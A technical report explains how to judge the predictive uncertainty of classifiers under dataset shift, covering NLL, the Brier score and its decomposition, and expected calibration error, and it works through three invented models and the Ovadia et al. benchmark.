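# Metrics for judging predictive uncertainty under dataset shift

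## Background: what is scored, and on what data

A probabilistic classifier assigns each input a probability for every class on a fixed list. Given a photograph, a classifier for ten kinds of object might assign 0.70 to "cat", 0.20 to "dog" and the remaining 0.10 across the other eight. These ten probabilities are the predictive distribution. If they are reliable, they are more useful than a label alone, because a clinic, for example, can act on confident predictions and send doubtful ones to a doctor. Checking their reliability is harder when the test data differ from the training data.

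Studies of predictive uncertainty under dataset shift mostly use four measures. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score compare the predicted probabilities for each case with its true class. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of cases. Accuracy-rejection curves show how accuracy changes as the least confident cases are removed. A method can rank high on one measure and lower on another, so saying that it "has better uncertainty" means little without specifying the measure.

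### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so that class k out of K gets the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is the confidence.

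In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn that people often misread softmax output as the model's confidence in a fuller sense, even though a network can extrapolate to near-certainty at a point far from all its training data. In the narrow sense, confidence is only a number output by the last layer, and whether it is reliable has to be tested empirically.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax changes the confidence without changing the predicted class. In the example above, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the probabilities approach equality as T grows and concentrate on the top class as T shrinks towards zero. They also prove that dividing by a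 temperature is the only kind of linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted class is right, cannot be used to judge the predicted probabilities. If a network gets 70% of a test set right, changing the softmax temperature T can move its confidence from barely above 1/K on every case, where K is the number of classes, to above 0.9999 on nearly every case, while its accuracy stays at 70%.

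### Calibration

A classifier's stated probabilities should match the observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the usual example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. This definition covers only the top class, and a stricter one applies the same condition to the probabilities of all the classes.

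Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy", and Guo and colleagues showed that a more accurate network can be less well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. Accuracy and calibration also diverged during the training of another 110-layer ResNet, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its NLL on the test data got worse.

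Those networks are now nearly a decade old, but Mattei and Loureiro still describe deep classifiers as often overconfident. They add that overfitting by large networks seems to be an incomplete explanation, because in theoretical work on logistic regression, calibration does not steadily improve or worsen as models grow.

### The methods under comparison

The baseline is a single network whose softmax output is used unchanged. Temperature scaling keeps that network and adds one parameter, the temperature T. Engineers choose the T that minimises NLL on labelled data held out from training, then divide the logits for every later input by that same T.

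The other methods average several predictive distributions:

- Monte Carlo dropout starts from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network several times and average the outputs.
- Variational inference replaces each fixed weight with a learned probability distribution and averages the predictions over random draws of the weights. In the version that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed, each weight typically has a mean and a standard deviation of its own, which doubles the number of parameters.
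- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained independently from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five by default. Each network sees the whole training set, in its own random order, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. They also tried giving each member a random resample of the data, and performance got worse.
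- BatchEnsemble, from Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, imitates a deep ensemble at a fraction of its storage. All members share one weight matrix W per layer, and member i multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix r_i s_iᵀ built from two vectors of its own. Four members add about 10% to the parameters of a 32-layer ResNet, where three further full networks would add 300%.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members never gives a confidence above the members' average confidence, and it gives a lower one whenever the members have no top class in common. Suppose one member assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", and another assigns 0.3 to "cat" and 0.7 to "dog". Their confidences average 0.8, but the averaged distribution has a confidence of only 0.6. Some of an ensemble's gain on a given score may therefore come from lower confidence alone, which a single network can also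 achieve by adjusting one temperature parameter.

The effect depends on the members disagreeing, and BatchEnsemble's members may not. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with four members on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members almost never differed in their predictions, even on shifted digits, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. The members of a deep ensemble differed in both their predictions and the direction of their weights. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the gap between their findings and the stronger results of Wen and colleagues largely to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for much longer. It is still unclear whether BatchEnsemble members disagree in large models.

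### Kinds of shift

The training inputs and labels have the joint distribution p(x, y). Dataset shift means the test data come from a different distribution q(x, y) over the same set of classes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, if a general clinic installs a classifier from a specialist hospital, the disease will be less common among the clinic's patients, even if X-rays of sick and healthy patients look the same at both places. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of disease for a given X-ray is then lower at the clinic, so a classifier that was perfectly calibrated at the hospital will be miscalibrated there.

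Shifts also differ in where they come from. In a synthetic corruption, a program degrades the test inputs. The standard collection comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather, and digital artefacts such as pixelation), each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also supplied one extra type per family for further experiments, prepared a version for CIFAR-10, and asked that nobody train networks on the corrupted images. Their own corruption score uses only error rates, and later work applied the collection to stated probabilities.

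Image corruptions fit the definition of covariate shift only loosely, though researchers usually classify them that way. A corrupted photograph keeps the label of the clean original even where noise has removed most of the evidence for that label. At high severity, the best possible forecaster would be less confident than on clean images, so a good score should reward lower confidence on severely corrupted ones.

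Natural shift occurs in real data rather than being generated by a program. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses eight image tasks with such shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and photographs from different places. In its chest X-ray task, the scanner, patient population and disease prevalence all change at once, which illustrates that the textbook categories of shift seldom occur separately in real data. The paper also cites earlier evidence that findings on synthetic corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts. This is a serious limitation because most published comparisons of calibration under shift use only synthetic corruptions.

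Inputs from classes the model was not trained on have to be scored differently. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, can only label a photograph of a house number as one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle, all of them wrong. NLL and the Brier score are undefined for such an input because both require the true class to be one of the model's classes. ECE can be computed, but only by counting every prediction as wrong. Researchers instead use measures such as how spread out the probabilities are, or how well confidence separates known from unknown inputs.

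The terms used in the literature do not clearly mark this distinction. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses "out-of-distribution" for both situations, and the "shifted" texts in its newsgroup experiment come from ten newsgroups that the classifier had never seen. These are unknown classes, so accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown texts makes sense only if every prediction on an unknown text counts as wrong.

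### The protocol of Ovadia and colleagues

That 2019 benchmark set the pattern for later comparisons, and its tables supply much of the published evidence on how ensembles rank against their alternatives under these metrics. Ovadia and colleagues compared single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they randomise only the last layer. The ensembles had ten members, and on the three main datasets the dropout and variational methods averaged 128 random draws per input. The benchmark predates BatchEnsemble by a year.

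Two of those datasets contain images. The researchers trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, then tested them on clean images and on 16 types of corruption at five intensities, giving 80 corrupted test sets per dataset. The 16 types omit at least one of the standard 15 and include others, such as Gaussian blur, so averages from this benchmark are not directly comparable with averages over the standard set.

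The third dataset, Criteo, records whether people clicked on online advertisements. It has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To create shift, the researchers replaced each categorical value, with a fixed probability, by a random new one, and raised that probability to make the shift stronger. This roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time in live systems. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a classifier that always predicts "no click" is right about 75% of the time. The researchers therefore reported the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen click gets a higher predicted click probability than a randomly chosen non-click.

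Some design choices affect what the scores can show. The researchers fitted the temperature on held-out data without any shift, as they would in practice if they had no labels for the shifted data yet. Except on ImageNet, they tuned every method's settings to maximise log-likelihood on such held-out data, so they used NLL both to select the models and to grade them. For the variational network on CIFAR-10, they made only one layer per residual branch random, removed batch normalisation (a standard rescaling step between layers) and changed the activation function. A difference between that method and the others could come from any of these changes.

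With 80 corrupted sets, each method has 80 values of each score. Ovadia and colleagues summarised these by quartiles, the values that cut a sorted list at one quarter, one half and three quarters. Their box plots show the quartiles over the 16 corruption types at each intensity. The tables in their appendix pool the corrupted versions of a dataset at every intensity.

### Three models for a worked example

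Published tables don't show why two scores disagree, because they omit the individual predictions. A small invented example can include them. It has two classes and 100 shifted test cases. Three models choose the same class on every case and are right on the same 70, so they differ only in their confidence in the chosen class. The other class gets the remaining probability.

| Model | Confidence, first 50 cases | Right | Confidence, other 50 cases | Right | Accuracy |
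|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 48 | 0.70 | 22 | 70% |
| B | 0.99 | 48 | 0.70 | 22 | 70% |
| C | 0.999999 | 48 | 0.70 | 22 | 70% |

Model A is calibrated as defined above, since 70 of its 100 predictions at 0.70 are right, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to pass to a person. Model B's confidence separates an easy half from a hard half but is too high in both. It is 0.99 on the easy half, where 96% of predictions are right, and 0.70 on the hard half, where 44% are right.

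Model C's confidence on the easy half is less than 0.01 higher than B's. On the two easy cases that both models get wrong, however, B gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and C gives it 0.000001. No single temperature turns B into C, because raising 0.99 to 0.999999 requires multiplying the logits by about three, which would also raise 0.70 to about 0.93. This report uses the same 100 cases for every metric that follows.

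## Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Both scores average a penalty over the test cases. Write p_1, …, p_K for the probabilities and y for the true class. The scores for one case are

NLL = −log p_y

Brier score = Σ_k (p_k − δ_k)²

where log is the natural logarithm and δ_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Lower is better, and a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 1 scores zero on both.

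### Why the true probabilities score best

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was responding to an old complaint that forecasters announced whatever would score well instead of what they expected. He illustrated his score with ten forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so announcing a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, and announcing 20% would have scored 0.44. A forecaster who can't tell wet days from dry ones therefore does best by always announcing the actual frequency of rain.

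Statisticians call this property propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and as strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and the proofs are short. Suppose the true probabilities are q_1, …, q_K and the forecaster states p_1, …, p_K. The expected Brier score is

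Σ_k [q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k²] = Σ_k (p_k − q_k)² + Σ_k q_k(1 − q_k).

The forecaster controls only the first sum on the right, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The expected NLL is

−Σ_k q_k log p_k = −Σ_k q_k log q_k + Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k).

Again, the forecaster controls only the last sum, which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, this sum is at least Σ_k (q_k − p_k) = 0, and it equals zero only when p = q.

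Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right top class gets the same score. Some scores that look natural are not proper at all. One example is the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the true class. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and states p, her expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, and she maximizes it by stating p = 1 instead of 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score is also improper for forecasts of continuous quantities.

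Every strictly proper score ranks the true probabilities first, but two such scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently. This matters under dataset shift, where every network's forecasts are imperfect.

### Three versions of the Brier score

Brier summed the squared errors over the classes, so his score runs from 0 to 2. With two classes, many researchers instead square the error of a single probability, such as the chance of rain, which gives half of Brier's score and runs from 0 to 1. A third version divides Brier's sum by K, the number of classes. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes this version as modern usage, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. It matches the one-probability form when there are two classes, but with 1,000 classes its worst possible value is 2/1,000, or 0.002.

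Ovadia and colleagues print the version that divides by K, but they don't appear to
have used it. Their median Brier scores on corrupted ImageNet images run from 0.667 to 0.766, more than 300 times the maximum under the printed formula, so these scores must be sums. Their Criteo scores must be sums too. Apart from one network that failed to train properly, the Criteo quartiles lie between 0.336 and 0.421. In the one-probability form, those scores would be worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every advertisement.

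A reader who relies on the printed formula could therefore be off by a factor of 1,000 when comparing results with another paper. NLL has a milder version of the same problem because Lane's multi-class formula also divides by K, while the usual one does not.

### What a confident error costs

The two scores differ most when a classifier gives the true class almost no probability. The table shows each score's penalty for a single case with two classes, using the one-probability form of the Brier score.

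| Probability given to the true class | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 0.999998 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

Each further tenfold drop in the probability assigned to the true outcome adds 2.30 to the NLL penalty, without limit, whereas the Brier penalty is bounded and is already close to its maximum when that probability is 0.01.

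The three models introduced above show what this does to a comparison:

| Model | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.70 on every case) | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B (0.99 on the easy half, 0.70 on the hard half) | 0.177 | 0.513 |
| C (0.999999 on the easy half, 0.70 on the hard half) | 0.177 | 0.692 |

C has a clearly better Brier score than A and nearly the same score as B, but it has the worst NLL. The reversal comes entirely from the two easy cases that C gets wrong. Each adds 13.8 to C's total NLL of 69.2 over the 100 cases, so 2% of the data accounts for 40% of C's score. Under the Brier score, the same two errors together add 2.00 to C's total and 1.96 to B's.

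Published results show the same pattern. Ovadia and colleagues could not get their variational network to train well on Criteo. Its median Brier score was 0.512, about a third higher than the single network's 0.385, but its median NLL was 7.479, more than nine times the single network's 0.788. A network that gave nearly all the probability to "no click" on every advertisement could produce these figures. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so its Brier score would stay near 0.5 as its probabilities approached 0 and 1, while its NLL would keep growing.

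A single case can also make the NLL infinite, if the model gives the true class a probability of zero. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, applied several recalibration methods to an image classifier (a vision transformer) and tested the results on 40,000 ImageNet images. Two of the methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, replace the network's probabilities with frequencies observed on held-out data, so they sometimes output exactly zero. Both had an infinite NLL, but their Brier scores were 0.272 and 0.241, compared with 0.227 for the unmodified network. Engineers can avoid the infinity by raising every zero to a small floor, but the reported NLL then depends on the floor. Each such case has a loss of 16.1 with a floor of 10⁻⁷ and 34.5 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵.

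Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity is a defect. Ovadia and colleagues list as a drawback of NLL that it can over-emphasise tail probabilities, meaning those close to zero. Lane grants that a good system should never rule out something that can happen, but thinks single data points should not have so much influence. He also worries about wrong labels. If an annotator mislabels one image in a test set of 100, and a network gave that image's true class a probability of 0.999999, the error raises the network's average NLL by about 0.14.

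The dispute is easier to judge in terms of decisions. Suppose a user acts whenever the stated probability of an event exceeds a threshold t, which she sets according to the relative costs of the two possible mistakes: a miss costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t. If the event happens after a forecast of p, she has missed it at every threshold above p. Adding up the cost of these misses with a constant weight of 2 on all thresholds gives

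∫ from p to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²,

which is the Brier penalty. With the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the same integral gives −log p. Gneiting and Raftery set out this correspondence, following earlier work by Schervish. The Brier score thus treats all thresholds as equally important. Under NLL the weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.999.

A clinic that accepts predictions without review only when confidence exceeds 0.9999 would review all 100 cases under model B. Under model C, it would accept 50 predictions without review, two of them wrong. This difference shows up clearly in NLL but hardly at all in the Brier score. If the clinic's threshold were 0.9, it would take the same actions under both models, and C's much worse NLL would be irrelevant to it.

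The Brier score has the opposite weakness, which Ovadia and colleagues describe as insensitivity to the probabilities of rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases and a forecaster puts its chance at 1 in 100,000, her expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than if she had stated the true rate, but her expected NLL is 46% worse.

Because of tail sensitivity, the measured gain from averaging a deep ensemble's predictions also depends heavily on which score is reported. Suppose one of two members gives the true class a probability of 0.000001 and the other gives it 0.5, so the averaged prediction gives it 0.25. The members' mean NLL is 7.25, and the averaged prediction's NLL is 1.39, which is 81% lower. Their mean Brier score is 0.625, and the averaged prediction's Brier score is 0.563, which is 10% lower. Averaging can never make either score worse than the members' mean, because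 both scores are convex in the probabilities.

### The other classes

NLL depends only on the probability assigned to the true class, while the Brier score depends on the whole vector of predicted probabilities. With more than two classes, the two metrics can therefore rank classifiers differently, even without extreme probabilities. Suppose that, with five classes, one classifier gives the true class 0.50 and each of the others 0.125, while a second gives the true class 0.55 and a single wrong class the remaining 0.45. The second has the better NLL, at 0.60 against 0.69. The first has the better Brier score, in its sum form, at 0.31 against 0.41, because the second puts all its remaining probability on one wrong class.

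Gneiting and Raftery report a theorem by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability assigned to what happened. Bernardo thought nothing else should count in judging a scientist's conclusions, which Gneiting and Raftery call debatable. For a classifier, whether the other probabilities should count again depends on how it is used. If a doctor will order tests for every disease with a probability above 10%, the probabilities of the wrong classes affect which tests she orders.

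### Splitting the Brier score into three terms

A total score combines several properties of a forecast, and for the Brier score the separation is simple algebra. Take a single event, such as "the predicted class is right", and suppose the classifier states only a few distinct probabilities for it. Group g contains a share w_g of the cases, all with the forecast p_g. The event occurs with frequency o_g in that group and with frequency o overall. The mean squared error within the group is

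(p_g − o_g)² + o_g(1 − o_g),

the squared gap between forecast and frequency plus the variance of the outcomes. The overall variance of the outcomes, o(1 − o), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. Substituting for the within-group part gives

Brier score = Σ_g w_g(p_g − o_g)² − Σ_g w_g(o_g − o)² + o(1 − o).

These terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies differ between groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, give the version for unlimited data, with conditional expectations in place of group averages, and call the second term sharpness. Gneiting and Raftery use "sharpness"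 differently, to mean how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes.

Other proper scores split in the same way. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved it for any strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. Let e(q) be the expected score of someone who states the true distribution q, and let d(p, q) be the extra expected penalty for stating p instead. Write γ for the forecast, π for the true distribution of outcomes among cases that receive that forecast, and π̄ for the overall class frequencies. Then

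expected score = e(π̄) − E[d(π̄, π)] + E[d(γ, π)],

which is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For NLL, e is the entropy and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert showed how to compute this decomposition from only three scores: the score of the original forecast, the score of a recalibrated forecast (each probability replaced by how often the event occurred when that probability was issued), and the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. Reliability is the first minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. For the worked example, with "the predicted class is right" as the event, this method gives the following.

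| Model | Score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brier | 0.2100 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| B | Brier | 0.2100 | 0.0676 | 0.0343 | 0.1767 |
| C | Brier | 0.2100 | 0.0676 | 0.0346 | 0.1770 |
| A | NLL | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 |
| B | NLL | 0.611 | 0.184 | 0.086 | 0.513 |
| C | NLL | 0.611 | 0.184 | 0.265 | 0.692 |

Models B and C have the same resolution because both separate the same easy half from the same hard half. A has no resolution and no miscalibration, so its score equals the uncertainty term. C is miscalibrated, so it beats A only if its resolution is larger than its miscalibration. This is true under the Brier score (resolution 0.0676, miscalibration 0.0346) but not under NLL (resolution 0.184, miscalibration 0.265).

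Bröcker showed that if one forecast contains all the information in another, it has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. This applies to C and A, because A's forecast never changes and so C contains all its information. But he also warned that a forecast with more resolution can still have a worse total score if it is unreliable, because its lack of reliability can outweigh the other forecast's lack of resolution.

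### Estimating the terms from real predictions

The worked example has only a few distinct confidences, but a network's confidences are almost all different, so each group would contain one case whose "frequency" is 0 or 1. Reliability would then equal the whole Brier score, and resolution would cancel uncertainty exactly. Lane concludes that the split is less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, who tend to say 10% or 20%.

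The usual remedy is to put similar probabilities into bins. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that the three terms then add up exactly to the Brier score of a coarser forecast, in which the bin's average replaces each probability. They do not always add up to the network's own score.

Sampling error distorts the binned terms as well. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard estimates overstate reliability, understate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. They also proved that no unbiased decomposition exists. If a classifier correctly states a probability of p for n cases, the observed frequency still varies by chance around p, and its expected squared distance from p is p(1 − p)/n. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.7 therefore has an expected reliability term of 0.0021 with one bin of 100 cases and 0.021 with ten bins of ten. The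 second figure is more than half of model B's real miscalibration. Reliability terms should be compared between test sets only when the numbers of cases per bin are similar, or a small shifted set will look worse calibrated than a large clean one.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) decomposes a score without using bins. It uses isotonic regression to fit the best non-decreasing curve from stated probability to observed frequency, then takes the score differences between the original forecast, the fitted one and the base rate. The resulting terms add up exactly to the original score, and the method works for proper scores in general. However, even a calibrated classifier will usually show some miscalibration by chance, because the fitted curve can never score worse than the original forecast on the data used to fit it.

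### Three ways for a score to change under shift

When a classifier's Brier score worsens on shifted data, its probabilities may no longer match observed frequencies, its predictions may no longer separate likely from unlikely outcomes, or the task may have become harder. The score's uncertainty term covers only the difficulty that comes from class frequencies, although *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes it as information about the general difficulty of the forecasting problem. If noise wipes out the evidence in a photograph, the uncertainty term stays the same and resolution falls, just as it would if the evidence were still there and the network had failed to use it.

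Label shift can improve the total Brier score while calibration gets worse. Suppose the classifier in the earlier hospital example gives every patient a 30% chance of disease, and 30% of the hospital's patients have it. Its Brier score, in the one-probability form, is 0.21, and its reliability term is zero. At the general clinic, where 5% of patients have the disease, the same forecast overstates the risk sixfold. Its reliability term rises to 0.0625, but the uncertainty term falls to 0.0475, so the total is 0.11, about half what it was at the hospital.

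For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of cases. Meteorologists often adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of gaming them shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

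In Criteo, Ovadia and colleagues randomised the categorical features and left the labels alone, so the shift doesn't change the uncertainty term, and any worsening of the Brier score must come from reliability or resolution. Their decomposition attributes most of it to reliability, which also seems to account for most of the ranking of the methods on the total score. As the shift grew, the deep ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method, but it stayed the best calibrated over most of the range, as measured by the reliability term. Dropout lost less on both terms and overtook the ensemble on total Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. The total scores alone show that the ensemble led for most of the range, but not that its predictions were becoming uninformative faster than those of the other methods.

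The Criteo totals also show how bad the miscalibration became. Clicks make up a quarter of the examples, so a constant forecast of 25% has a Brier score of about 0.375 in the sum form. Every method had a score of 0.393 or worse on at least a quarter of the shifted test sets. On those sets the reliability term was larger than the resolution term, so a constant forecast would have scored better than each of the trained networks. Recalibrating on labelled shifted data could have removed much of this error, since most of it was in the reliability term. Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data did not remove it, and its median score was 0.391, compared with 0.385 for the same kind of network without scaling. Dividing logits by a constant is reversible, so it doesn't change resolution and can affect the total only through reliability.

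### The case for reporting a proper score first

The main argument for treating a proper score as the primary measure is that it penalises lost information as well as miscalibration. A classifier can improve its expected score by discarding information, as model A's lead over model C on NLL shows, but only if it was miscalibrated and the drop in miscalibration outweighs the lost resolution. Calibration measures ignore the lost information. Chidambaram and Ge demonstrated the problem with the vision transformer described above. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, then used that number as the confidence for every test image and divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 85.14%. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, compared with 2.59% for temperature scaling, which made this the best method they tried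 when judged by accuracy and ECE alone.

It was also useless for deciding which predictions to trust, and both proper scores worsened as a result, NLL from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers on calibration report little beyond accuracy and ECE. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend that new work always report NLL or the Brier score as well.

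One objection to using a single total is that it doesn't show which property failed. Lane makes a similar objection, noting that NLL conflates accuracy with calibration and that a perfectly calibrated classifier does not generally reach zero on it. In the worked example, suppose a fourth model has a confidence of 0.99 on the easy half and 0.81 on the hard half. Its Brier score is 0.211, practically the same as model A's 0.210. Recalibration would lower the fourth model's score to 0.142 but would not help A, which is already calibrated and needs better information about which cases are hard. An engineer who knew only the two totals could not tell which repair each model needed.

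The objection is sound and is a reason to report more than the total score, but it does not justify using calibration error as the main metric. An improvement in NLL or Brier score supports the claim that one method's probabilities are better overall, on those cases and with that score's weighting of errors. It does not show that the method is better calibrated, since higher accuracy or a different temperature can produce the same improvement. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting the total together with a calibration measure derived from the same score, so that a reader can see whether resolution fell as calibration improved. The reliability term is one such measure. Ovadia and colleagues note that ECE does not come from the decomposition of any proper score, and they included it because it is popular and intuitive.

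## Expected calibration error: what it measures and what it ignores

ECE is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. It uses only the confidence in each predicted class and whether that class was right, not the probabilities of the other classes.

### The calculation

Guo and colleagues set out the usual version:

1. Record the confidence of every prediction and whether the prediction was right.
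2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width (10 to 20 is typical) and sort the predictions into them by confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy.
4. Multiply the absolute difference between the two by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up the results.

As a formula, with n_m of the n predictions in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |acc_m − conf_m|.

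The three models of the worked example fill only one or two bins each:

| Model | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | |
| | 50 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.145 |
| C | 50 | 0.999999 | 0.96 | 0.04 | |
| | 50 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.150 |

ECE ranks model A first, followed by B and C, even though A's confidence doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. On the same 100 cases, the Brier score ranks the models B, C, A, and NLL ranks them B, A, C.

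### The quantity behind the estimate

ECE estimates the true calibration error,

E |P(predicted class is right | confidence = p) − p|,

where the average runs over the confidences p that the classifier outputs. As with the reliability term, researchers use bins to approximate the conditional probability, which introduces errors of its own.

The true calibration error is also a strange quantity to estimate, because it can jump when the predictions hardly change. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show this with two equally common inputs, the first always labelled 0 and the second always labelled 1. A forecaster who gives both a probability of 0.5 has no calibration error. If she changes the first to 0.499 and the second to 0.501, both predictions move closer to the labels, but her calibration error rises to 0.499.

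The same can happen to model A, if its 100 cases stand for the whole population. Raising its confidence to 0.7001 on the 70 cases it gets right and lowering it to 0.6999 on the other 30 increases its true calibration error from 0 to 0.42. Its Brier score barely changes. The new confidences separate right from wrong perfectly, so resolution rises by 0.21 and offsets a 0.21 rise in the reliability term. A reader who saw only the calibration error would conclude that the model had become much worse.

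### Choices inside the definition

ECE assesses only the probability given to the top class. Lane distinguishes this from classwise calibration, in which each class's probability must match that class's frequency, and from full multiclass calibration, in which the whole vector of probabilities must be right jointly. Suppose a classifier gives every patient probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three diseases that occur with frequencies of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With enough data its ECE is zero, even though the classifier gives the third disease only a third of its true probability.

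Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, retrained simple classifiers on handwritten digits, randomizing a larger share of the labels each time. As the models became less confident, ECE, which uses only the top class's probability, left out more and more probabilities large enough to matter. Severe dataset shift plausibly has a similar effect, because the top prediction is then wrong more often.

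Nixon and colleagues proposed several replacements. Static calibration error bins each class's probabilities separately and averages over the K classes:

SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / n) |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) does the same with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, because a network's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and leave most equal-width bins nearly empty. Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) also drops every probability below a cut-off such as 0.01, because softmax gives most classes tiny probabilities that would otherwise outweigh the rest.

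SCE and ACE average over classes, which changes their scale. The absolute errors on one case sum to at most 2 over all K classes, so neither metric can exceed 2/K, which is 0.2% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Chidambaram and Ge report an ACE of 9.44% for their vision transformer on that dataset, so they must have used a different formula, most likely equal-count bins applied to the top class alone. Two papers that report "ACE" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

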